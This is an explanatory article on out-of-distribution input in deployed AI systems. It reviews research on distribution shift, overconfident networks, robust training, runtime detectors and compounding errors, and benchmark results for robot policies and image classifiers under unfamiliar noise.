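# Out-of-distribution noise in deployed AI systems and the limits of robust training

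## The argument and the terms it uses

Many AI systems act on sensor readings or text. A self-driving car steers using its cameras, a robot arm grips objects that appear in an image, and a software agent works from web pages and messages. Developers train these systems on recorded or simulated examples, and they work best on input that resembles those examples. In use, the input often differs. Low sun washes out a camera, a bad connection delays frames, or a floor has a pattern that no training image contained. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution, or OOD. To keep it from causing harm, they study training that makes a system tolerate more of it and checks that run while the system is in use.

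A common argument holds that a deployed system needs both. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, state it at the start of a study of simulated driving, and it divides into three claims:

1. The failure claim: unfamiliar noise and distractions can make a system act unsafely.
2. The coverage claim: robust training reduces sensitivity to some kinds of noise, but developers cannot anticipate every condition that the system will meet.
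3. The detection claim: a system that checks its input during use can catch part of what training missed, and can then act more cautiously.

These claims need different amounts of evidence. A single documented accident establishes the failure claim, but doesn't show how often such accidents happen. The weak version of the coverage claim is that no list of conditions is ever complete. The strong version is that training a system to handle the listed conditions does little to help it with unlisted ones, which could be false even if the weak version is true. The detection claim needs the most evidence, because the alarm has to go off on dangerous input and only rarely on ordinary input, and whatever the system does next has to be safer than carrying on.

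### A camera-guided car

A policy is the part of a system that turns an observation into an action. In a car that steers by one forward camera, the policy takes in an image and outputs a steering angle and a brake pressure. If engineers train that policy on two million images from one city, nearly all taken on dry days, the training distribution is the range of those images and how often each kind appears. Snow that appears in only forty of them is barely part of it. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use, such as driving at night in a second city, or driving in the first city during a summer with more roadworks than usual.

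The car also has an operating domain, the conditions in which its makers approve it to run. The training images need not match those conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defined an operating domain for a system that finds the runway during an aircraft's landing and checked a public training set for that task against it. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64%, fell inside that domain.

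Systems that act face a further difficulty that a program for sorting photographs does not. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) points out that an error in a closed loop changes the observations that follow, and errors compound. If glare makes the car drift towards the kerb, the next image shows the road from an angle that is rare in training data collected from careful drivers.

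### Where a shift can enter

Glare enters through the camera, but a change anywhere in the loop between car and road can upset the policy. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the change by writing one step of the loop as a product of probabilities. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for each step. Let s stand for the state of the world, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward. Then:

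p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

Training and use can differ in any factor on the right. The starting situation, p(s), changes if the car begins its trips in an underground garage instead of at the kerb. Mud on the lens changes p(o | s), because the same road produces a different image. Ice changes p(s′ | s, a), the way the world responds, because the same brake pressure gives a longer stop. The reward changes if the operator starts penalising late arrivals. The policy as it runs, p(a | s, o), can also change without new learning, for instance if engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip.

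Some shifts do not show up in the observations at first. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Suppose the probability of starting on the left changes to 0.3 and the camera now mirrors its image. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so a check on the images alone finds nothing until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

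A method's success against one of these changes is poor evidence that it will succeed against another. Wibowo and colleagues examined published benchmarks and grid-world experiments and found that no single method performed best under every shift. They conclude that anyone who claims robustness should name the components tested.

### Noise, distraction, novelty and attack

Within the observation itself, four things can be unfamiliar, and they call for different responses.

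Noise is corruption that hides or falsifies information. Zollicoffer and colleagues list glare that whitens the whole frame, random static, blocked patches, colour fringes and stale frames. A distraction is accurate input that is irrelevant to the task but can still change the car's action, such as a poster of a red traffic light in a shop window. In both cases the car should drive as though the disturbance were absent. In a new but real situation, such as a fallen tree or a flooded underpass, the car has to react to the unfamiliar part of the image. Lastly, an opponent may search for a perturbation that makes the policy fail, such as a pattern of stickers on a stop sign, whereas random noise hits the policy's weak points only by chance.

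Zollicoffer and colleagues observe that an AI system cannot distinguish the noise in an observation from the part it should act on. A brown band across the lower half of a car's camera image may be mud on the lens or water on the road. If the car discards whatever is surprising, it will correctly ignore the mud, but it will also ignore the water and drive into it.

Specialists also distinguish covariate shift, where the input's appearance changes but the right answer stays the same, from semantic shift, where the input contains something new, such as a class of object absent from training. They disagree about whether attacks count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists them among the usual ways of constructing OOD test data, while Dario and colleagues count them as a source of errors on familiar input,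 since people cannot see the alteration.

### Why a network answers anyway

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns any array of numbers of the right size into an action or a label. It has no output for rejecting an input unless developers build one. In a classifier, the last operation (the softmax) converts the score f for each class into a share of confidence, exp(f) divided by the sum of exp(f) over all classes. The shares always add up to 1, so a network with the classes "cat" and "dog" divides all its confidence between those two, whatever the picture shows.

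A network trained to choose between two labels can strongly favour one even when neither makes sense. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane. Training favours features that separate cats from dogs, and nothing in it requires features that separate either animal from aircraft. If the aeroplane happens to share a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, the network can label it a dog with high confidence.

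*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a more general result for a very common type of network, one built from pieces that are each linear. When an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays within one linear piece. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to α, and the top class's share of confidence approaches 1. The theorem does not directly cover images, because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values have an upper limit, but measurements also showed high confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on artificial noise.

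Some evidence supports a milder picture. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that outputs drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, though adversarial inputs were an exception. The constant is close to the best single answer for the training data if the input is ignored. For a classifier, that means low confidence spread over the classes. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that fixed constants inside the network dominate the output.

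The two findings are compatible. Confidence did fall in Hein and colleagues' experiment, but too little to be of much use. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the ordinary test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. A constant answer is also not always cautious. For a car trained to match human steering angles with a squared-error penalty, the best constant answer is the average angle, which on most roads means straight ahead. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a scoring rule that makes the best constant answer a safe one. They give 1 point for a correct label, minus 4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess then averages minus 3.5, so abstaining is the best answer for a network that gets no usable signal.

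### Robust training

Robust training means training on varied, corrupted or worst-case inputs so that the system tolerates them later. Its simplest form is data augmentation. Engineers take a recorded image, add blur, static or a different background, and train the system to act as it did in the original recording. This works for changes that don't affect the correct action. *GreenWAM* (2026), a paper on a model for robot arms, reports that replacing backgrounds in the training images raised success in randomised scenes by 13.1%. This kind of editing cannot prepare the arm for a table 3 cm higher, because the arm would have to move differently, and editing images adds no new movements to the recordings.

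Randomised simulation ("domain randomisation") can vary the movement too. Developers train in a simulator and change its friction, masses, delays, lighting and sensor noise from one run to the next. He and Xu trace the visual version to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector purely on synthetic images with random textures, lights and camera positions. The detector located real objects to about 1.5 cm. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the method helps when real conditions fall within or near the simulated range but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. Widening the range may make a policy slow and imprecise on the ordinary robot, because the policy must cope with very different conditions.

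A third approach trains for the worst case. Developers choose a set of possible conditions and look for the policy with the highest worst-case score across that set. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write this as max over π of inf over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P), where π is the policy, 𝒫 the set of conditions and J the expected total reward. The calculation excludes conditions outside 𝒫. In practice, developers often train a second network as an opponent, which learns, for example, which pushes knock a robot over. He and Xu judge that the resulting caution is worthwhile when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

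Chen and colleagues also compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 220 simulated disturbances. The robust group led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups got worse as the disturbances grew. Their test of a robot policy that works from images and instructions shows how hard it is to guess which disturbances will reduce performance. The strongest blur altered the image by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change seven times as large barely reduced it.

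*ReShoot* (2026) is evidence against the strong reading of the coverage claim. It describes a method for generating new versions of recorded robot demonstrations with altered scenes. Training on a mix that included these versions improved success by 22.5 points under changed camera viewpoints and by 12.1 points under sensor noise, although the alterations changed neither the viewpoint nor the noise. The overall gain was smaller, from 82.3% to 85.5%, and performance on reworded instructions fell. Still, training on some variations clearly can help with others that nobody listed.

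### Detection during use

Runtime detection starts with a score that measures how unusual the current input or behaviour is. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to a person. Zollicoffer and colleagues take their score from a world model, a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, and suggest pulling over as one fallback.

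Detectors can compute scores from the input image, the confidence of the output, or the activity of the network's inner layers. Dario and colleagues compute four properties of each input image, including its brightness and the amount of edges, and flag values at the extremes of the training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that European aviation guidance treats the inner layers as a separate target alongside input and output because an image can look normal and yield a confident number even when the features that normally support that number are missing inside the network.

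Choosing the threshold means trading false alarms against missed problems. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, and recall is the share of true problems that raise one. Lowering the threshold increases both. A machine that runs all day can raise many false alarms even at a low false positive rate. At 30 images a second, a rate of 0.1% gives one about every 33 seconds. The fallback is also risky, because a car that pulls over has to find the verge, possibly with the same blinded camera.

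Developers can measure a detector's false positive rate on ordinary data. They can't measure its recall on unforeseen input in the same way because, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out, nobody has a representative sample of such input. The ignorance behind the coverage claim therefore also makes it hard to prove that a detector works. Narrow checks are easier to verify. In that paper's example, driving outside Germany accounts for half of all use outside the intended conditions. If a check recognises 99% of those cases and is credited with nothing else, it catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of the total.

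### Unfamiliar input and unsafe behaviour

Unfamiliar input is an imperfect warning sign, although the discussion so far has relied on it as one. Four examples involving the camera-guided car show this.

| | The car acts safely | The car acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A dry street in daylight; the car keeps its lane | An ordinary crossing in daylight; the network misses a pedestrian |
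| Unfamiliar input | A house in a colour absent from training; the car keeps its lane | Low sun whitens the image; the car keeps its speed towards a queue |

A detector of unfamiliar input raises an alarm for cases in the bottom row, but safety requires an alarm for cases in the right-hand column. The detector therefore causes a needless stop for the painted house and raises no alarm when the system misses the pedestrian.

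Guérin and colleagues measured both kinds of mismatch. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. After the first step the images already differed from the training data, but the classifier was still right on most of them, so the point at which an image counts as unfamiliar is partly a matter of choice. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images had a changed appearance or had been attacked, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real detectors changed depending on whether they were scored on unfamiliar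 images caught or errors caught. A high score for spotting unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that a detector makes a system safer.

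## Control policies tested with unfamiliar backgrounds, colours and camera angles

Simulated robots allow a direct test of the failure claim, because researchers can change what a policy sees while keeping the task and the physics the same. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of this kind on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of reinforcement learning exercises. Working only from images, a policy has to catch a ball in a cup, swing up a pole on a cart, make a simulated cheetah run, spin an object with a finger, reach a target with an arm, or walk. In the original suite the view, lighting and background are constant, so every change in the image matters to the task, and a policy trained there gets no practice in ignoring irrelevant changes.

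### Policies trained on clean images

Stone and colleagues trained policies for 500,000 steps in the unaltered scenes, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt. Plain SAC averaged 265 out of a possible 1,000 points across the six tasks, and plain QT-Opt averaged 372. Random cropping, a form of data augmentation that trims each training image slightly differently, raised those averages to 836 and 820.

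They then ran the trained policies in scenes with new object colours, new camera positions or real video blended into the background. Each change had a strength from 0 to 1.

| Change | Strength at which the best policies lost half their score | What that strength means |
|---|---|---|
| Object colours | 0.6 | Each colour channel shifts by up to 60% of its range |
| Camera position | 0.2 | The view turns by up to 18 degrees, from 0.9 to 1.3 times the usual distance |
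| Background | Below 0.1 | The video makes up less than a tenth of the blended backdrop |

Background changes hurt performance the most. That ranking depends partly on how Stone and colleagues defined the three scales, which have no common unit, but a faint video behind the robot is a small change by any ordinary standard, and nothing in the video affects the right action. It made little difference whether the change stayed fixed or moved during the run.

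Training with the changes present helped a lot against new backgrounds, somewhat against new camera positions and hardly at all against new colours. As the number of background videos used in training grew, the policy's scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

Combining the changes reduced scores more than the separate results suggested. QT-Opt with cropping scored 343, or 42% of its clean score, when mild, moving versions of all three changes were present in both training and testing. Separately, the camera, colour and background changes had left it with 80%, 97% and 87% of its clean score, which would combine to 68% if the effects were independent. At the next level of difficulty it scored 103, barely better than a policy whose camera pointed away from the task.

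### Why small errors grow

A policy whose actions affect what it sees next can lose most of its score even if most of its actions are correct. Each error leads to a less familiar view and makes another error more likely, as when a car drifts towards the kerb. The effect is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, and a skilled expert seldom needs to recover from a mistake. A policy that makes a mistake therefore causes its own distribution shift, even if the background and camera are unchanged.

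Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let ε be the policy's error rate in situations that the expert visits, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If π is the learned policy and π* the expert, then:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the expected extra cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if each error affects only one step. If errors compound, the upper bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much.

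The expected number of errors can reach 10 because ε is an average over all 100 steps. Suppose a policy errs 10% of the time on the first step and never on the other 99, provided it is still on the expert's path. Its average error rate is 0.001. If a wrong first step makes it err on every later step too, the expected number of errors is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The total is lower when the chance of a first error is spread evenly over the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a policy that makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and errs on every step after that. With the same ε and task length, it makes about 4.9 errors on average.

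The extra cost depends heavily on whether mistakes are recoverable. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that it is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action, followed by expert behaviour, can add to the cost. If u is 3, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3. In DAgger, their method for keeping ε low, the policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the training data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard remedy. Its drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout.

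Later theoretical results differ on how fast errors grow with task length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation from recordings alone can avoid the squared growth. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, their result requires a logarithmic training penalty and a single network that is shared across all steps and can represent the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as tasks got longer. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that error can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, as motor commands are, even in systems that look well behaved. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the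 optimistic guarantees suit discrete choices because they require matching the expert more closely than is possible with continuous actions.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured how small action errors affect a robot's path in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Robot policies often plan a short run of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before using new observations. Goyal altered one action by about the size of the policy's usual error, replayed the rest unchanged and tracked the gap between the altered and original paths. In recordings of a lifting task, the gap grew fast enough to double within 24 steps from 21% of starting points. It did not shrink at a comparable rate from any starting point, and the rest showed no clear change. Over the first 8 steps alone, the gap clearly grew from 70% of starting points.

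Gaps therefore opened quickly and then mostly levelled off, which is milder than exponential growth. Giving the policy a new observation after every step often stopped the gap from growing but rarely shrank it. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly, because copying good demonstrations does not reliably produce it.

### Robot models pretrained on large data

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers pretrain them on large collections of images, text and robot recordings. Some newer ones also use a world model. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a common test made up of simulated household tasks such as putting cream cheese in a basket.

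*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports how 17 policies performed on eight of these tasks under 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two of the changes took effect before the robot started, and the other 20, such as moving the target or cutting off a camera, occurred during the task. The table gives average success rates for seven of the policies.

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Changes fixed before the start | Changes during the task |
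|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Across all 17 policies, fixed changes lowered the success rate by an average of 32 percentage points, and changes during the task lowered it by 26.5. The effect varied widely by type of change. π0.5 succeeded 92.5% of the time with recoloured objects and 94.2% with a new table texture, both close to its baseline of 93.3%. It never succeeded when the camera had moved before the start, and it succeeded only 0.8% of the time with a fixed delay or other change in timing.

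In 2021, unfamiliar backgrounds were the worst problem for the small policies that Stone and colleagues trained from scratch. The new models usually tolerate them but fail when the geometry changes. Results on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier benchmark with seven kinds of fixed change, show the same pattern. The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), and those for ΔWAM from *ΔWAM* (2026).

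| Success on LIBERO-Plus | All changes | Background | Lighting | Robot's starting position | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6% | 34.8% | 8.1% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 93.3% | 88.7% | 31.9% | 56.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 80.03% | 94.05% | 94.92% | 60.77% | 65.67% |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | 94.1% | 86.8% | 96.2% | 60.9% |

ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on the unchanged tasks. ΔWAM had the best total score in its comparison, but another model beat it by 14.9 points on camera changes. One design in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, though its overall score was close to OpenVLA-OFT's.

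A moved camera is harder to handle than a new background because it changes which movement is correct for a given image. During training, a cup at a certain place in the picture always requires a similar reach, but after the camera moves, that place in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) attributes part of the problem to models that express every movement in one fixed set of coordinates. Its alternative uses coordinates that depend on the current observation and reached 69.7% under camera changes.

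"Camera change" also covers more than one condition. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT cut its success under LIBERO-Plus camera changes from 56.4% to 10.4%. Under fixed camera changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the version without the wrist camera succeeded 65% of the time, against 15% for the version with it. The results probably differ because the benchmarks move different cameras and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes errors in how the cameras line up with each other. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could draw the wrong conclusion about which sensor to rely on.

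### Changes during the task and changes in combination

The same change can have a different effect if it happens during a task rather than before it. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container for an object was moved before the start, but 29.2% when it was moved after the robot had picked up the object. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success for a fixed change and 60.8% for one during the task. This may be partly because a change during the task leaves the start normal and some of the camera movements were temporary.

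Taking new observations more often did not consistently improve success. On five difficult changes introduced midway through a task, average success across five policies was 21.6% when each policy finished its planned chunk of actions before taking a new observation. It rose to 24.1% when the policies took observations twice as often, but fell to 19.2% at eight times as often. This fits Goyal's finding that new observations seldom lead a policy to correct its error.

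Holding the robot still after a disturbance helped more. It raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, though it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. The experimenters knew when the disturbance came, but a deployed robot would have to detect it. Researchers who build failure predictors for robots are working on this problem.

Combined changes produced the most extreme results. Five policies succeeded 70% to 88% of the time when the fit between an object and its container changed, and 87% to 99% when objects were recoloured, but only 9% to 13% when both changed. Such different policies all scored near 12.5%, or one task in eight, so the combined scenes may have made most of the tasks close to impossible for any of them. Milder combinations did much less damage. The same policies succeeded 75% to 87% of the time with new object colours, a new table texture and a lighting change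 during the task.

### How far larger models and more varied data help

Newer models do far better in altered scenes than older ones, but it is unclear whether model size is the reason. OpenVLA-OFT starts from the same pretrained network as OpenVLA and differs in its fine-tuning and inputs, yet its LIBERO-Plus score is 54 points higher. Even without the wrist camera, it scored 55.8%, 40 points above OpenVLA. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes no comparison of models that differ only in size.

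The evidence for more varied pretraining data is somewhat better. π0.5, the successor to a model called π0, learned from a wider mix of data. It succeeded 66.7% of the time under fixed changes, against 38.6% for π0. Most of that improvement reflects greater skill at the ordinary tasks, since the drop from the unchanged tasks was about the same for both models, at 26.6 and 25.1 points. When the changes happened during the task, the drop was smaller for π0.5, at 19.5 points against 28.4 for π0. The two models differ in other ways too, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its model beat earlier ones on LIBERO-Plus after fine-tuning only on the standard LIBERO tasks, so some tolerance comes without training on any of the listed changes.

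Training on particular changes can produce large gains against those same changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 recordings from altered scenes and 800 from ordinary ones. On new tasks with the same five kinds of change, average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the gain came from tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With camera changes, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

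Another comparison partly supports the strong version of the coverage claim. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on LIBERO-Plus data, which includes altered scenes, and another on the original tasks alone. On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, they scored 59.2% and 59.3% respectively under fixed changes, and 63.8% and 64.3% under changes during the task. Training on LIBERO-Plus's changes gave no overall advantage on those in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, even though both benchmarks vary cameras, lighting and backgrounds. But *ReShoot* found clear benefits for changes absent from its training, so transfer evidently depends on which changes developers train on and which they test, as it does for image classifiers trained on different kinds of noise.

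A sizeable drop remains in every case. The best average under fixed changes was MolmoAct2's 71.2%, down from 97.2%, and the best under changes during the task was LingBot-VA's 81.8%, down from 98.5%. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that no amount of training data will prevent a deployed robot from eventually meeting a situation it handles badly. Agia bases this on the variety of everyday settings, and the benchmarks cannot prove it. They do show that current models still fail under changes a designer could easily have listed, such as a camera at a slightly different angle.

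### Lost tasks and harm

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* counts an episode as a success if the robot completes the task in time and as a failure otherwise, so its scores don't measure harm. A robot that fails because it stands still until time runs out gets the same zero as one that fails after sweeping a coffee pot off the stove. A robot that completes the task loses no points for anything its arm hits along the way.

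These benchmarks measure task performance, not harm. The Distracting Control Suite sums rewards, and LIBERO-Plus reports success rates. The results are strong evidence that unfamiliar scenes make policies fail at their tasks, but the failure claim is about unsafe action. Testing it would require a separate record of events such as collisions, excessive force or dropped objects.

Some of the behaviour behind the failures looks dangerous. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that high-scoring models carried out the usual grasp even after someone had replaced or removed the target object. A robot that stops because it cannot find the object also fails the task, but one that closes its gripper where the object used to be is a danger to a person whose hand is in the way. The models also moved in nearly the same way when the instruction consisted of meaningless tokens, so they may score well on reworded instructions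 partly because the wording has little effect on what they do.

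## Image classifiers trained on one kind of noise and tested on another

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of the coverage claim than robots do, because a wrong label doesn't change the next image, so errors cannot compound. Researchers can also apply the same corruption to thousands of photographs and compare a network that trained on it with one that did not. The first large study suggested that robust training barely helps against corruptions the network did not train on. Later work found much more transfer, though not for every corruption.

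### Two similar kinds of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks on twelve kinds of image distortion. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but worse on the other distortions. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every image a bottle.

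Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks directly on distorted images. Two of the distortions were kinds of random pixel noise that look like static to a person. Uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount within a fixed range. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, a fifth of them in the test below. The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 6.25%.

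| Training images | Tested on ordinary colour photographs | Tested on uniform noise | Tested on salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour photographs | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Uniform noise and colour photographs | 97.9% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
| Both kinds of noise | 10.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Eight conditions, without salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
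| Eight conditions, without uniform noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| People, for comparison | 88.5% | 45.6% | Not measured |

The network trained on uniform noise easily beat people on that noise, but did no better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise. It also failed on ordinary colour photographs, which it had not been trained on. Adding colour photographs to its training data fixed that failure, but accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise was still 6.2%. A network trained on both kinds of noise did well on both, so the network had enough capacity to handle them. Even training on eight different conditions raised accuracy on the noise left out of training to only 11% to 14%.

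Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on every distortion is not feasible because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. This is the weak version of the coverage claim. Their results for these two kinds of noise also supported the strong version, that training on some conditions does little to improve performance on conditions left out of training.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

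A year later, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why training on noise improves accuracy on some corruptions and reduces it on others. Their explanation treats any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form its fine detail.

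Most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve to every pixel, has equal strength at all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This helps against other corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, including many kinds of blur. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the broad patterns, so the same network does worse on them.

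Ordinary networks use fine detail, including some that people can hardly see. Yin and colleagues kept only the fine detail in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes, and a network trained on these images still classified more than half of the test images correctly. They then added single wave patterns to ordinary test images and found that noise training made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency waves but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones.

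They also tested the explanation without noise training, by adding a filter that removes fine detail from images before they reach the network. If reliance on broad patterns causes the losses in fog and low contrast, the filter should cause them too. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Shot noise imitates the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise resembles salt-and-pepper noise.

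| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Filter that removes fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% |

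The filter reproduced the pattern of gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and low contrast. On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy across 12 corruptions from 50.9% to 57.4%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 47.4% in fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% at low contrast. A developer who checked only the average would have missed these losses.

The explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the network had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because broad patterns carry so much of the information in photographs. Training on noise that matches the frequencies of an expected corruption is therefore not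 a reliable way to prepare for it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so a result for one network may not apply to another.

More varied training avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that its developers selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. Training with the remaining mixture still raised accuracy to 86.1% on average, 94.6% in fog and 95.3% at low contrast. Accuracy fell on only one of the 15 corruptions.

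### Noise training that carried over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) showed in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training on plain noise can also help against many kinds of corruption if developers set it up carefully. They used ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression.

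Further training with Gaussian noise on half of the images raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network already trained on clean photographs, from 39.2% to 49.4% on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images. Some of that gain came from the benchmark's own noise categories, but without them accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on images with glass blur and from 45% to 55% on pixelated images. On clean photographs it fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

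Accuracy did not improve in fog or at low contrast, as the frequency explanation would predict. But it fell only from 46% to 44% in fog and stayed at 39% at low contrast. Keeping half of the training images clean may have limited the losses, whereas Yin and colleagues had added noise to every training image.

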